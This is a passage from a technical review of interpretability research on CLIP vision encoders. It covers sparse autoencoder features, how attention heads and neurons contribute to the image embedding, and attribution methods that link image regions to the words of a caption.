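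Random directions don't necessarily undermine the claim about depth, because if they mostly picked out colours in an early layer and objects in a late one, the layers would still differ in the way the common account requires. An untrained network is a more important control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that sparse autoencoders often score about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. A comparable test for CLIP would label the features of an untrained copy at every depth. If the shift from colours to objects appeared there too, training could not be the explanation. Such a shift seems unlikely, since probes for high-level content do much worse on untrained encoders, but neither *VisualScratchpad* nor Dorszewski and colleagues include this control.

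### Tests on image encoders

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the interpretability score for language models to images. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a chatbot caption every square. A language model then inferred from the captions what a feature responds to, and used that explanation to predict the feature's activation on squares from other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

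Three types of autoencoder were tested on SigLIP, DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer, using three sets of images. The reconstructions always explained at least 89% of the variance, but the average interpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This score didn't correlate strongly with any of the other common measures, so a developer could improve an autoencoder on one of those measures without making its features easier to understand.

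The low scores have other possible explanations. Captions of small squares lose much of the visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, so a clear feature for an unusual texture could score badly. Most of the autoencoders also weren't very sparse. One type had about half of its features active at once and another had about 20%, whereas Ro and colleagues allowed about 30 features out of 24,576, or 0.1%. The only type with fewer than 1% active had the highest interpretability score in six of the nine combinations of encoder and picture set. In a user study, people's scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62, but the study used 14 pictures and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

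Comparing features with human annotations avoids some of these problems. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. A feature that represents the attribute should change between the two pictures, while one that only correlates with it in ordinary photographs should not. They tested autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 and found that moderate dictionary sizes worked best and that enlarging the dictionary can make features match the attributes less well. Similar pairs could also separate features that respond to stripes from those that respond to zebras, if someone made the pairs for that purpose and ran them at every layer.

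Features can also vary from one training run to the next, but this instability doesn't explain much of the difference between models in how well people could localise features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people understand sparse features in vision models, trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start. Keeping only the features that had a reasonably close match in the second run changed the models' localisation scores by at most 0.033.

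*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's own training, so the embedding is already a list of mostly inactive features and no separate autoencoder is needed. These features did better than existing open autoencoders for CLIP on all three measures compared, including how clear the features are and how few are active at once. Most of them respond to both images and captions. These multimodal features meet a stricter definition of the term than the Spider-Man neuron, which responds to a word only when the word appears in a picture.

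## Which layers and heads write the final embedding

Testing the second premise, that the output is built from high-level content, requires working backwards from the image embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues showed that this takes no extra training, because a vision transformer's output is already a sum of separate contributions.

### The embedding as a sum

Because the tokens are running sums, the class token after the last layer equals its starting value plus everything the blocks added to it on the way. The final matrix $P$ is linear, so multiplying the whole sum by $P$ is the same as multiplying each part and adding up the results. Writing $M(I)$ for the embedding of picture $I$ and $[\cdot]_{\mathrm{cls}}$ for the class token's share of a block's output,

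$$M(I) = P[Z^0]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\left[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})\right]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\left[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)\right]_{\mathrm{cls}}.$$

The first term is the same for every picture. The two sums contain one term for each attention block and one for each MLP.

The attention terms split further. In head $h$ of layer $l$, the class token collects a vector from every token $i$, weighted by the attention $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ that it pays to that token:

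$$P\left[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})\right]_{\mathrm{cls}} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ computes a token's value and converts it back to the token's full length. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, which gives 98,688 terms, one for each combination of layer, head and token. Summing the terms over tokens gives each head's contribution, while summing over layers and heads gives each patch's contribution. The patch contributions can be shown as a heatmap.

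All the terms lie in the joint space, so one can take the dot product of each term with any caption vector. These dot products add up to the caption's dot product with the whole embedding. If "a dog on a beach" scores high for a picture, one can therefore calculate how much of the score came from, say, head 6 of layer 22.

Layer normalisation complicates this slightly. Many versions of CLIP apply it to the class token just before $P$:

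$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This isn't linear, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the whole token. Gandelsman and colleagues record both values while the network processes the picture and then treat them as constants. What remains is a rescaling, which they merge into $P$, and a fixed shift, which they divide equally among the terms. The sum is then exact for that picture. The normalisation at the input of each block changes what the block computes, but the block still adds its result to the running sum.

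### Which terms matter

Each term in the sum is a component's direct effect, or what it adds to the output itself, not counting what it changes in later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues measure how much a direct effect matters with mean-ablation. They replace the term with its average over the ImageNet validation set and check how far zero-shot accuracy falls. This removes only the part of the term that varies from picture to picture.

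The experiment covered three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Averaging the direct effects of all 24 MLPs in ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging the MLPs' direct effects lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in the smaller ViT-B/16 and by 1.7 in the larger ViT-H/14. Averaging the direct effects of every attention block except the last four changed accuracy little, but averaging those four as well reduced it drastically.

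The class token also attends to itself within the attention blocks. Replacing that contribution with its average across images lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Nearly all the information that distinguishes one embedding from another therefore comes from patch tokens, through attention heads in the last four layers.

### How TEXTSPAN labels a head

The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads. To find out what each one contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TEXTSPAN. It needs the head's contributions to many pictures and a pool of candidate texts, and it works as follows:

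1. Turn every text into a vector with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of the vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
2. For each text, compute the dot product of its vector with the head's contribution to each picture. Choose the text for which these numbers vary most.
3. Subtract the chosen direction from all the head's contributions and from all the remaining text vectors.
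4. Repeat until the list has the desired length.

Suppose a head's contributions to four pictures are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "orange" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The variances are 4.5 for "red", 3.06 for "orange" and 0.5 for "round", so "red" comes first. Subtracting the "red" direction leaves "orange" at (0, 0.6) with a variance of 0.18, while "round" still has 0.5 and comes second. The subtraction keeps the list from filling up with near-synonyms. However, a text far down the list may rank there because of a small leftover part of its vector, so the whole sentence can poorly describe what the head adds.

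For many heads, the first few texts share an obvious theme. The table shows some of them, with layers numbered from 0 to 23.

| Head | Theme | Some of the top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 21, head 9 | Colours | "Image with a purple color", "Image with a pink color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 10" |
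| Layer 21, head 11 | Locations | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 22, head 7 | Seasons | "Crisp autumn leaves", "A photo taken in the summer" |
| Layer 20, head 10 | Unclear | "A bowl", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" |
| Layer 21, head 6 | Unclear | "thrilling motorsport race", "Urban street fashion" |

The counting head's list includes groups of people and written numerals. Like the Spider-Man neuron, the head seems to mix what is in the scene with the text written there. The colour heads show that some fairly low-level content also reaches the embedding.

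Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations for the heads whose roles are unclear. Some heads may have no coherent role, the pool may lack texts that describe a head's role, or several heads may have a clear role only in combination.

To test the labels, they replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 chosen texts and replaced every other term in the sum with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it looks, because a head in ViT-L/14 can only write in 64 independent directions, so 60 directions nearly fill its space whatever their labels are. ChatGPT's descriptions also gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length tested, down to ten texts per head, which is more informative.

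### Removing heads by their role

If the labels are right, removing the location heads should make the embedding less sensitive to where a picture was taken. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a land bird on water for a water bird. They picked out the location heads by reading the TEXTSPAN lists, replaced each head's direct effect with its average across images, and measured accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

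| Heads averaged | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose from 48% to 73% for land birds on water and from 66% to 78% for water birds on land. It changed by a point or less for birds in their usual surroundings. So, at least in this model, information about the background and information about the bird reach the embedding largely through different heads. ViT-H/14 gained much less, and its accuracy for water birds on water fell by 7.5 points.

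The test doesn't show how abstract the background information is. Water is often blue and land is often green or brown, so a head that contributed only the dominant colour of the surroundings could cause the same errors.

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) also tested the specific roles of heads in the smaller CLIP models. They switched heads off by setting the heads' attention weights to zero, which also changes what later layers receive. Without its location heads, a ViT-B/16 model correctly named the country where a photograph was taken in 14.1% of cases, down from 22.8%. Removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

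They also found that heads with a consistent theme matter more than others. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, ten heads each had five top texts that all fit one concept. Switching these heads off lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off ten random other heads lowered it much less. But six of the ten consistent heads are in the last layer, while ten heads drawn at random from the rest would include fewer than two from that layer on average. Part of the difference may therefore come from the heads' position rather than their consistency.

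The largest effect comes from heads that respond to printed words. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse network to split the output of each late head into features. In some heads, most features fired on pictures that had nothing in common except text. They then made the class token attend only to itself in those heads, so that the heads could pass it nothing from the patches. Average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one benchmark of objects with misleading words attached, and fell from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary photographs.

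Typographic attacks, such as writing dollar signs over a photo of a dog, work mostly through a limited set of late heads. CLIP recognises objects nearly as well without these heads. This is good evidence for the second premise, because the intervention changes the output as expected from the labels and was tested on several models.

### How much the labels depend on the candidate texts

TEXTSPAN can only return texts from its pool, and the pool used for the table of heads favours themes that the researchers had already noticed. Gandelsman and colleagues first had ChatGPT write general image descriptions. When they noticed patterns in the results, they asked for more texts of the same kind, such as colours and letters, and ended up with 3,498 texts. A head that varies with colour can show a clean list of five colours only if the pool has enough colour descriptions.

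With a second pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet categories, fewer texts per head were enough to reach a given accuracy. With 60 texts per head, the two pools gave about the same accuracy, as we would expect if almost any 60 directions are enough.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) object in *From Weights to Concepts* that such labels depend on the pictures as well as the pool of candidate texts, and that a concept missing from the pool can produce a misleading label. For example, if a direction represents "a red apple" and the pool has only "red" and "apple", a method that picks the nearest text will return one and omit the other.

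Their alternative method, which uses no pictures, factors each head's matrix $W_{VO}$ into 64 pairs of directions, one that the head reads from a token and one that it writes in response. It then expresses each written direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large public database of everyday concepts. To keep the explanation readable, the algorithm favours concepts that resemble those already chosen.

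Gentile and colleagues studied the same ViT-L/14 model, so one can compare their published examples with the TEXTSPAN lists. In layer 22, head 7, which TEXTSPAN associates with seasons, their strongest direction corresponds to "late december", "winterwear" and similar concepts. In layer 20, head 4, where the TEXTSPAN list starts with pairs and trios of people, it corresponds to "two girls" and "doublepack". One direction in the location head of layer 21 corresponds to beaches in southern California. The heads' roles therefore remain similar with a different pool of text and without any images. However, Gentile and colleagues selected the examples, and both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder.

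They also repeated the Waterbirds test, this time setting the removed parts to zero instead of to their average. Removing the heads chosen with TEXTSPAN raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 68.0%. Removing only the individual directions related to backgrounds raised it to 70.6%, which suggests that a whole head is a slightly coarse but reasonable unit to remove. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 45.1%.

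The number of heads with a clear role is much less certain. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TEXTSPAN to the last four layers of six CLIP models. They had ChatGPT name a theme for each head, judged by hand whether at least three of the head's five texts fit it, and concluded that larger models are easier to interpret. *Pruning the Paradox* used three chatbots as judges for the same six models and counted a text as fitting only if all three agreed.

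| Model and training data | Three or more texts fit, by hand (2024) | Three or more texts fit, by chatbots (2025) | All five texts fit, by chatbots (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 56% | 84% | 33% |

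For the LAION version of ViT-B/16, the share of heads with a mostly consistent theme is 17% by one count and 77% by the other. Whether larger models do better also depends on the count. When all five texts have to fit, ViT-L/14 scores highest for each supplier of training data, but by the chatbots' looser count, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores lowest of OpenAI's three models. It seems safe to say that some late heads have narrow roles and many do not.

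### Why a late direct effect can hide early work

A direct effect shows where content enters the output, but an earlier layer may have computed that content. The direct effects of the last four attention layers therefore don't establish that these layers turn image features into scene content.

A toy network with two layers shows how much the two can differ. The input is again a picture with two pixels, $a$ and $b$ (0 for black, 1 for white), and the network has to detect whether $a$ and $b$ are different. It has one patch token, which starts as $(a, b, 0)$, and a class token, which starts as $(0, 0, 0)$. The output is the class token's third number.

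In layer 1, the attention block does nothing. The MLP has two neurons, $\max(0, a-b)$ and $\max(0, b-a)$, and adds their sum to the third number of each token. In layer 2, one attention head copies the patch token's third number to the class token, and the MLP does nothing.

| Pixels | Patch token after layer 1 | Layer 1 adds to class token | Layer 2 adds to class token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
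| black, black | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| black, white | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| white, black | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| white, white | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer 1 alone compares the pixels, but its direct effect is always 0, so mean-ablating that effect changes nothing. Mean-ablating the direct effect of layer 2 replaces the answer with 0.5 for every picture. By the standard of the CLIP experiments, only layer 2 matters, even though it only copies a number.

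CLIP's late heads resemble this copying head. For given attention weights, the formula for $c_{i,l,h}$ is linear in the patch token (apart from the normalisation). A head can weight patches differently and combine their contents, but it can't perform a step like $\max(0, a-b)$ on those contents. If a head contributes "isosceles triangle" to the embedding, then either the patch tokens already contained that information in linearly extractable form, or the attention pattern supplied it. This fits the probing results, where much of the content on the patch tokens was easiest to read before the last layer.

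The same caution applies to the heads for printed words. Liu and colleagues cut the route from the patches to the class token. This would remove the words from the embedding whether those heads decoded the letters themselves or only passed on what earlier layers had decoded.

### The effects of neurons through later heads

One remedy is to measure a component's indirect effect by changing its output and letting all later layers respond. This works in the toy network, where replacing what layer 1 adds to the patch token with its average, 0.5, makes the head copy 0.5 every time, so the answer is lost.

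In real networks, later components often compensate for the damage, which researchers call self-repair. A follow-up, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measures something in between. The second-order effect of a neuron in an MLP is what it contributes to the output by way of later attention heads. Suppose that neuron $n$ of layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}$ on token $i$ and adds the vector $p_i^{l,n} w^{l,n}$ to that token. Its second-order effect is

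$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right).$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the picture, and the second is a fixed vector in the joint space. In the toy network, the formula correctly gives the neuron $\max(0, a-b)$ a second-order effect of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and 0 otherwise.

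In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11, mean-ablating the second-order effects of all neurons in a layer reduced ImageNet accuracy most in layers 8 to 10. These layers come just before the attention blocks with the largest direct effects, in layers 9 to 11. Accuracy was 29.6% after removing the second-order effects of layer 9, but 52.3% after replacing the same neurons' activations and letting the change propagate through the later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair.

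The MLPs therefore matter, even though they have almost no direct effect. They change the patch tokens, and the attention heads then carry the results to the class token. In a ViT-L/14 model, the damage was smaller and spread over more layers, which makes the computation harder to locate.

A single neuron's second-order effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images and lies roughly along one direction of the joint space. Gandelsman and colleagues expressed these directions as sums of text vectors and found that most neurons combine several concepts. For example, neuron 2914 of layer 9 contributes towards "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet".

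They used such coincidences to fool CLIP. For a pair of categories, they found unrelated words that the relevant neurons shared with the wrong category, then had an image generator add those things to pictures of the right category. For dog and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated pictures fooled the model, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs, 5 to 8 out of 100 did. These rates are modest, but they show that the neurons' concepts affect the model's answers to new pictures.

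The measure covers only routes that go from a neuron through one attention head straight to the output, so it misses neurons that act through other neurons. For example, a neuron in layer 3 that detects fur and feeds a "dog" neuron in layer 9 could have almost no second-order effect. The measure also ignores how a neuron changes the attention weights.

### Neurons and heads in ResNet-based CLIP

The decomposition into layers doesn't work for CLIP's convolutional encoders, because their final value isn't the sum of separate contributions from the layers. These ResNets also add each block's output to a running sum, but then set negative values to zero. If one block contributes 3 and the next −2, the result is 1. Setting negatives to zero for each contribution separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

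Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore decompose only the last step. After the final convolutional block, CLIP's ResNets use a layer of attention heads to pool all positions into the embedding, and this step is linear once the attention weights are known. The embedding is then a sum over neurons $n$ of the final block, heads $h$ and positions $i$:

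$$M(I) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^h\, z_i^n\, W_{VO}^{n,h},$$

where $z_i^n$ is the neuron's activation at a position, $a_i^h$ is the attention to that position, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector for each pair of neuron and head.

Bu and Gandelsman report that using one direction per neuron-head pair gives the same ImageNet accuracy as the original model, 70.7%, while using one direction per neuron gives 66.9%. The result for pairs follows from the formula, because each pair contributes a fixed vector scaled by numbers that depend on the image. A neuron has one such vector for each head, and the mix of these vectors changes from image to image.

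It is less predictable that few pairs matter. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the 20% of pairs with the largest contributions and averaged the rest, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Some pairs also have a narrower meaning than their neuron. One neuron contributes most to pictures of butterflies, but when paired with one particular head, it contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Many pairs still mix unrelated concepts. As with the transformers, the decomposition shows what the last step adds to the embedding, but not how the earlier blocks came to represent butterflies.

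### Tracing MLP outputs back through the layers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tried to trace content further back. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two of CLIP's smaller transformers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input it predicts what an MLP will output. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of every earlier layer can help with the prediction. If $z_i$ are the sparse features computed from the tokens that enter the MLP of layer $i$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $j$ is

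$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i \to j}.$$

Each layer's share of the prediction can then serve as a score for how much that layer contributed.

To check that the transcoders are faithful, Chatzoudis and colleagues used them in place of the MLPs in ViT-B/32 and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100. Replacing the MLPs for the class token in all 12 layers left accuracy at 61.7%, the same as the original. But this is an easy test, because the MLPs' direct effects on the class token matter so little. In a harder test, they replaced the MLPs for all tokens. Accuracy held up when they did this in the last five layers (62.1%), but fell to 51.1% when they did it in all 12. The transcoders are therefore least reliable as a substitute for the early processing of patches, where one would most like to see how the model gets beyond edges and textures.

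In ViT-B/16, each MLP's output for patch tokens came mostly from features of its own layer, while its output for the class token came from features of many layers. Some early layers scored as high as the last layer for the class token. Chatzoudis and colleagues infer that the class token gathers content throughout the network.

They tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring layer's share from the prediction for the last MLP. In ViT-B/32, this lowered accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers preserved accuracy. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the drop from removing the top layer was only 0.3 points. Even the larger drop is hard to interpret, because removing a layer's share also removes the part that is the same for every picture, which mean-ablation would have kept.

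A more basic difficulty is that the tokens are running sums, so the same information is often available in several layers, and a transcoder can use any of them. Ordinary transcoders, which use only the MLP's own layer, replaced the MLPs about as well as those that use several layers (61.4% for the class token in all layers on CIFAR-100). The class token's MLP outputs can therefore be computed from the features of earlier layers, but they don't have to be. The method also leaves out attention, which carries content from the patches to the class token.

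## Which parts of the image support a match with a caption

Splitting CLIP's embedding by attention head shows which components of the model contribute to it. To find which parts of the image matter, researchers use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the parts of its input. CLIP's output is the similarity between an image vector and a caption vector. For a fixed caption, this similarity depends only on the image, and an attribution method scores each patch by its contribution to the match. The scores form an attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap. The same photograph has different maps for the captions "dog" and "car".

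A probe tests what information a layer holds, while attribution traces the match score back to the parts of the image it depended on. Some attribution methods measure how much each patch adds to the score, others how quickly the score changes when a patch changes slightly, and others how much the score drops when a patch is removed. Two attribution maps can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

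### Five ways to score a patch

The most direct method uses the patch contributions from the decomposition of the embedding. If $c_i$ is everything that the attention heads collect from patch $i$, and $y$ is the caption vector, the patch's score is

$$H_i = c_i \cdot y.$$

Gandelsman and colleagues used these scores for segmentation, which separates an object from its background. They computed the map for "An image of a {class}", subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, and kept the patches that scored above a threshold. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly. Its mean intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best older method. CLIP's training included no outlines, so this is good evidence that the content in the embedding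 comes largely from the object itself.

Gradient-weighted maps use the gradient, which measures how fast the similarity $s$ changes with some quantity inside the network. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, compute

$$H_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Bigr), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of patch $i$ in the last attention layer, $o$ is what that layer adds to the class token, and $c$ indexes the entries of each vector. The weight $\lambda_i$ replaces the class token's attention weight on patch $i$. Real attention weights concentrate on very few patches, so Zhao and colleagues compute $\lambda_i$ by rescaling the products of queries and keys to run from 0 to 1. They also run the layer with one head instead of several. Both changes make the maps cleaner, but the maps then come from a slightly altered model.

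A third family passes relevance through the attention layers. CheferCAM, also known as GAME, keeps a table $R$ of how much each token draws on each patch, and updates it at every layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^l R, \qquad \bar{A}^l = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{l,k}} \odot A^{l,k}\right)^{+}.$$

$A^{l,k}$ holds the attention weights of head $k$ in layer $l$, $h$ is the number of heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. If the weighted attention from the class token to token 5 is 0.5 in the second layer, and the weighted attention from token 5 to patch 9 is 0.4 in the first, patch 9 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 along this route. Outlier tokens attract attention whatever the caption mentions, so this method wrongly shows them as bright spots in the background.

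Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, avoid this by using the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the attention. At each layer they average all the tokens, compare the result with the caption to get a score $s^l$, and compute how $s^l$ would respond to a little more attention on each patch:

$$E = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^{l}_{k,i,\cdot}}\right)^{+}.$$

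The inner sum runs over the heads and over the $n+1$ tokens that do the attending, which leaves one number per patch.

The last family adds noise. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replace a layer's vectors $f$ with a mixture of $f$ and random noise $\varepsilon$, and search for the mixture that hides as much as possible while keeping the match:

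$$\max_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(g(Z), y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad Z = \lambda \odot f + \sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon.$$

The function $g$ is the remaining layers, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and the KL term measures how much information about the picture gets past the noise. Where $\lambda$ stays close to 1, the match depends on that part of the picture. The search always rewards preserving the match, so it highlights something even when the caption doesn't fit the picture. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call these results forced explanations. Their version learns how reliable each image-caption pair is and reduces the influence of unreliable pairs on the map.

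### Scoring pairs of words and regions

All of these methods give each region one number for the whole caption. To see what that leaves out, take a photograph of a dog next to a red car with the caption "a dog beside a red car". Suppose that hiding parts of the picture and parts of the caption gives these similarities:

| | Full caption | "a red car" | "a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
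| Dog hidden | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Car hidden | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

With the full caption, hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.08 and hiding the car lowers it by 0.07. A map of single regions contains only these two numbers, so it highlights both objects about equally. The map would be the same if the last two columns were swapped, as they would be for a model that mistook dogs for cars. The map therefore can't show whether CLIP matched the dog with "dog".

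The other columns can. When the caption mentions the dog, hiding the dog costs 0.08. When the caption is only "a red car", hiding the dog raises the similarity by 0.04. The difference, 0.12, measures how much the dog region and the word "dog" contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. In general, the interaction of a region and a word is

$$s(\text{both shown}) - s(\text{region hidden}) - s(\text{word hidden}) + s(\text{both hidden}).$$

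| | "dog" | "red car" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Car region | −0.03 | 0.11 |

A score for a single region is a first-order attribution, and a score for a pair is a second-order attribution. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the same four-term difference, with a black image and a blank caption as the hidden versions. They show that it equals a sum over pairs of an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$:

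$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r_i)\left[\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\right](b_j - r'_j).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the real image and caption, and $r$ and $r'$ are the blank ones. $J^a_{ki}$ is how strongly the $k$-th number in the image embedding depends on image feature $i$, averaged along a straight line from the black image to the real one, and $J^b$ is the same for the caption. Adding up the features within each token gives one score for each patch-word pair.

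The scores add up to the similarity itself only if the black image and the blank caption have near-zero similarity to everything, which is only approximately true. Moeller and colleagues also apply the formula to tokens late in the two encoders, because applying it at the input takes a lot of computation. By that stage, a patch token contains information from other patches.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hide tokens instead of using gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, treats patches and words as players in a cooperative game whose payoff $\nu(M)$ is the similarity when only the tokens in the set $M$ are visible. It then looks for the scores $e$ that best predict the payoff:

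$$\min_e\ \mathbb{E}_M\Bigl[\bigl(\nu(M) - e_0 - \sum_{i \in M} e_i - \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Each token stays visible with probability $p$. The solution gives the weighted Banzhaf interactions, where $e_{ij}$ is the four-term difference from the example, averaged over random choices of which other tokens are visible. Setting $p$ to 0.7 makes the scores depend more on inputs that CLIP can handle, because images with most patches missing look like nothing in its training data.

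A ViT-B/16 model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs to score. This is still feasible because CLIP encodes images and captions separately, so a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions need only 2,000 encoder runs to give a million similarities.

To compare methods, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects. They measured the share of the total score that had the right sign, meaning positive between a word and its own photograph and negative elsewhere. With four objects, Grad-ECLIP reached 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. FIxLIP reached 0.85 at a $p$ of 0.7, and Moeller and colleagues' method reached 0.92. First-order methods like Grad-ECLIP fail here because they give each region a single number, which can't be right for four different words. The success of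 the two second-order methods shows that CLIP itself keeps the four objects largely separate.

### What word-region scores reveal about CLIP

Moeller and colleagues applied their method to COCO photographs containing objects that the caption also mentions. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the patch with the highest score for an object's name lay inside the object's box in 79% of cases. When a picture had two such objects, the score between an object and its own name was positive 97% of the time, and the score between an object and the other object's name was negative 66% of the time. Mismatches therefore often lower the similarity CLIP computes, like the −0.03 in the example. Moeller and colleagues also replaced one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible alternative, which lowered both the similarity and the score for the object's region in about 95% of cases.

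How well these encoders locate an object named in a caption varies widely by object. In a CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection, an average of 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 7% for "snowboard". About half of the worst failures in three models came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. Training an encoder to match whole images with whole captions does little to make it distinguish a bat from a baseball field.

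Printed words also interfere with caption matching. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction in the picture linked the word "doll" in the caption to a patch showing the word "dollar".

Zhao and colleagues found that the map for a phrase is nearly the sum of the maps for its single words. Over 30 photographs, the map for an adjective and noun together had a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the sum of the two separate maps, compared with 0.787 to their product. For "white horse" on a picture without a white horse, the map was close to the one for "horse" alone. One would expect a sum if CLIP matched the adjective and the noun separately. A product would highlight only regions that fit both words.

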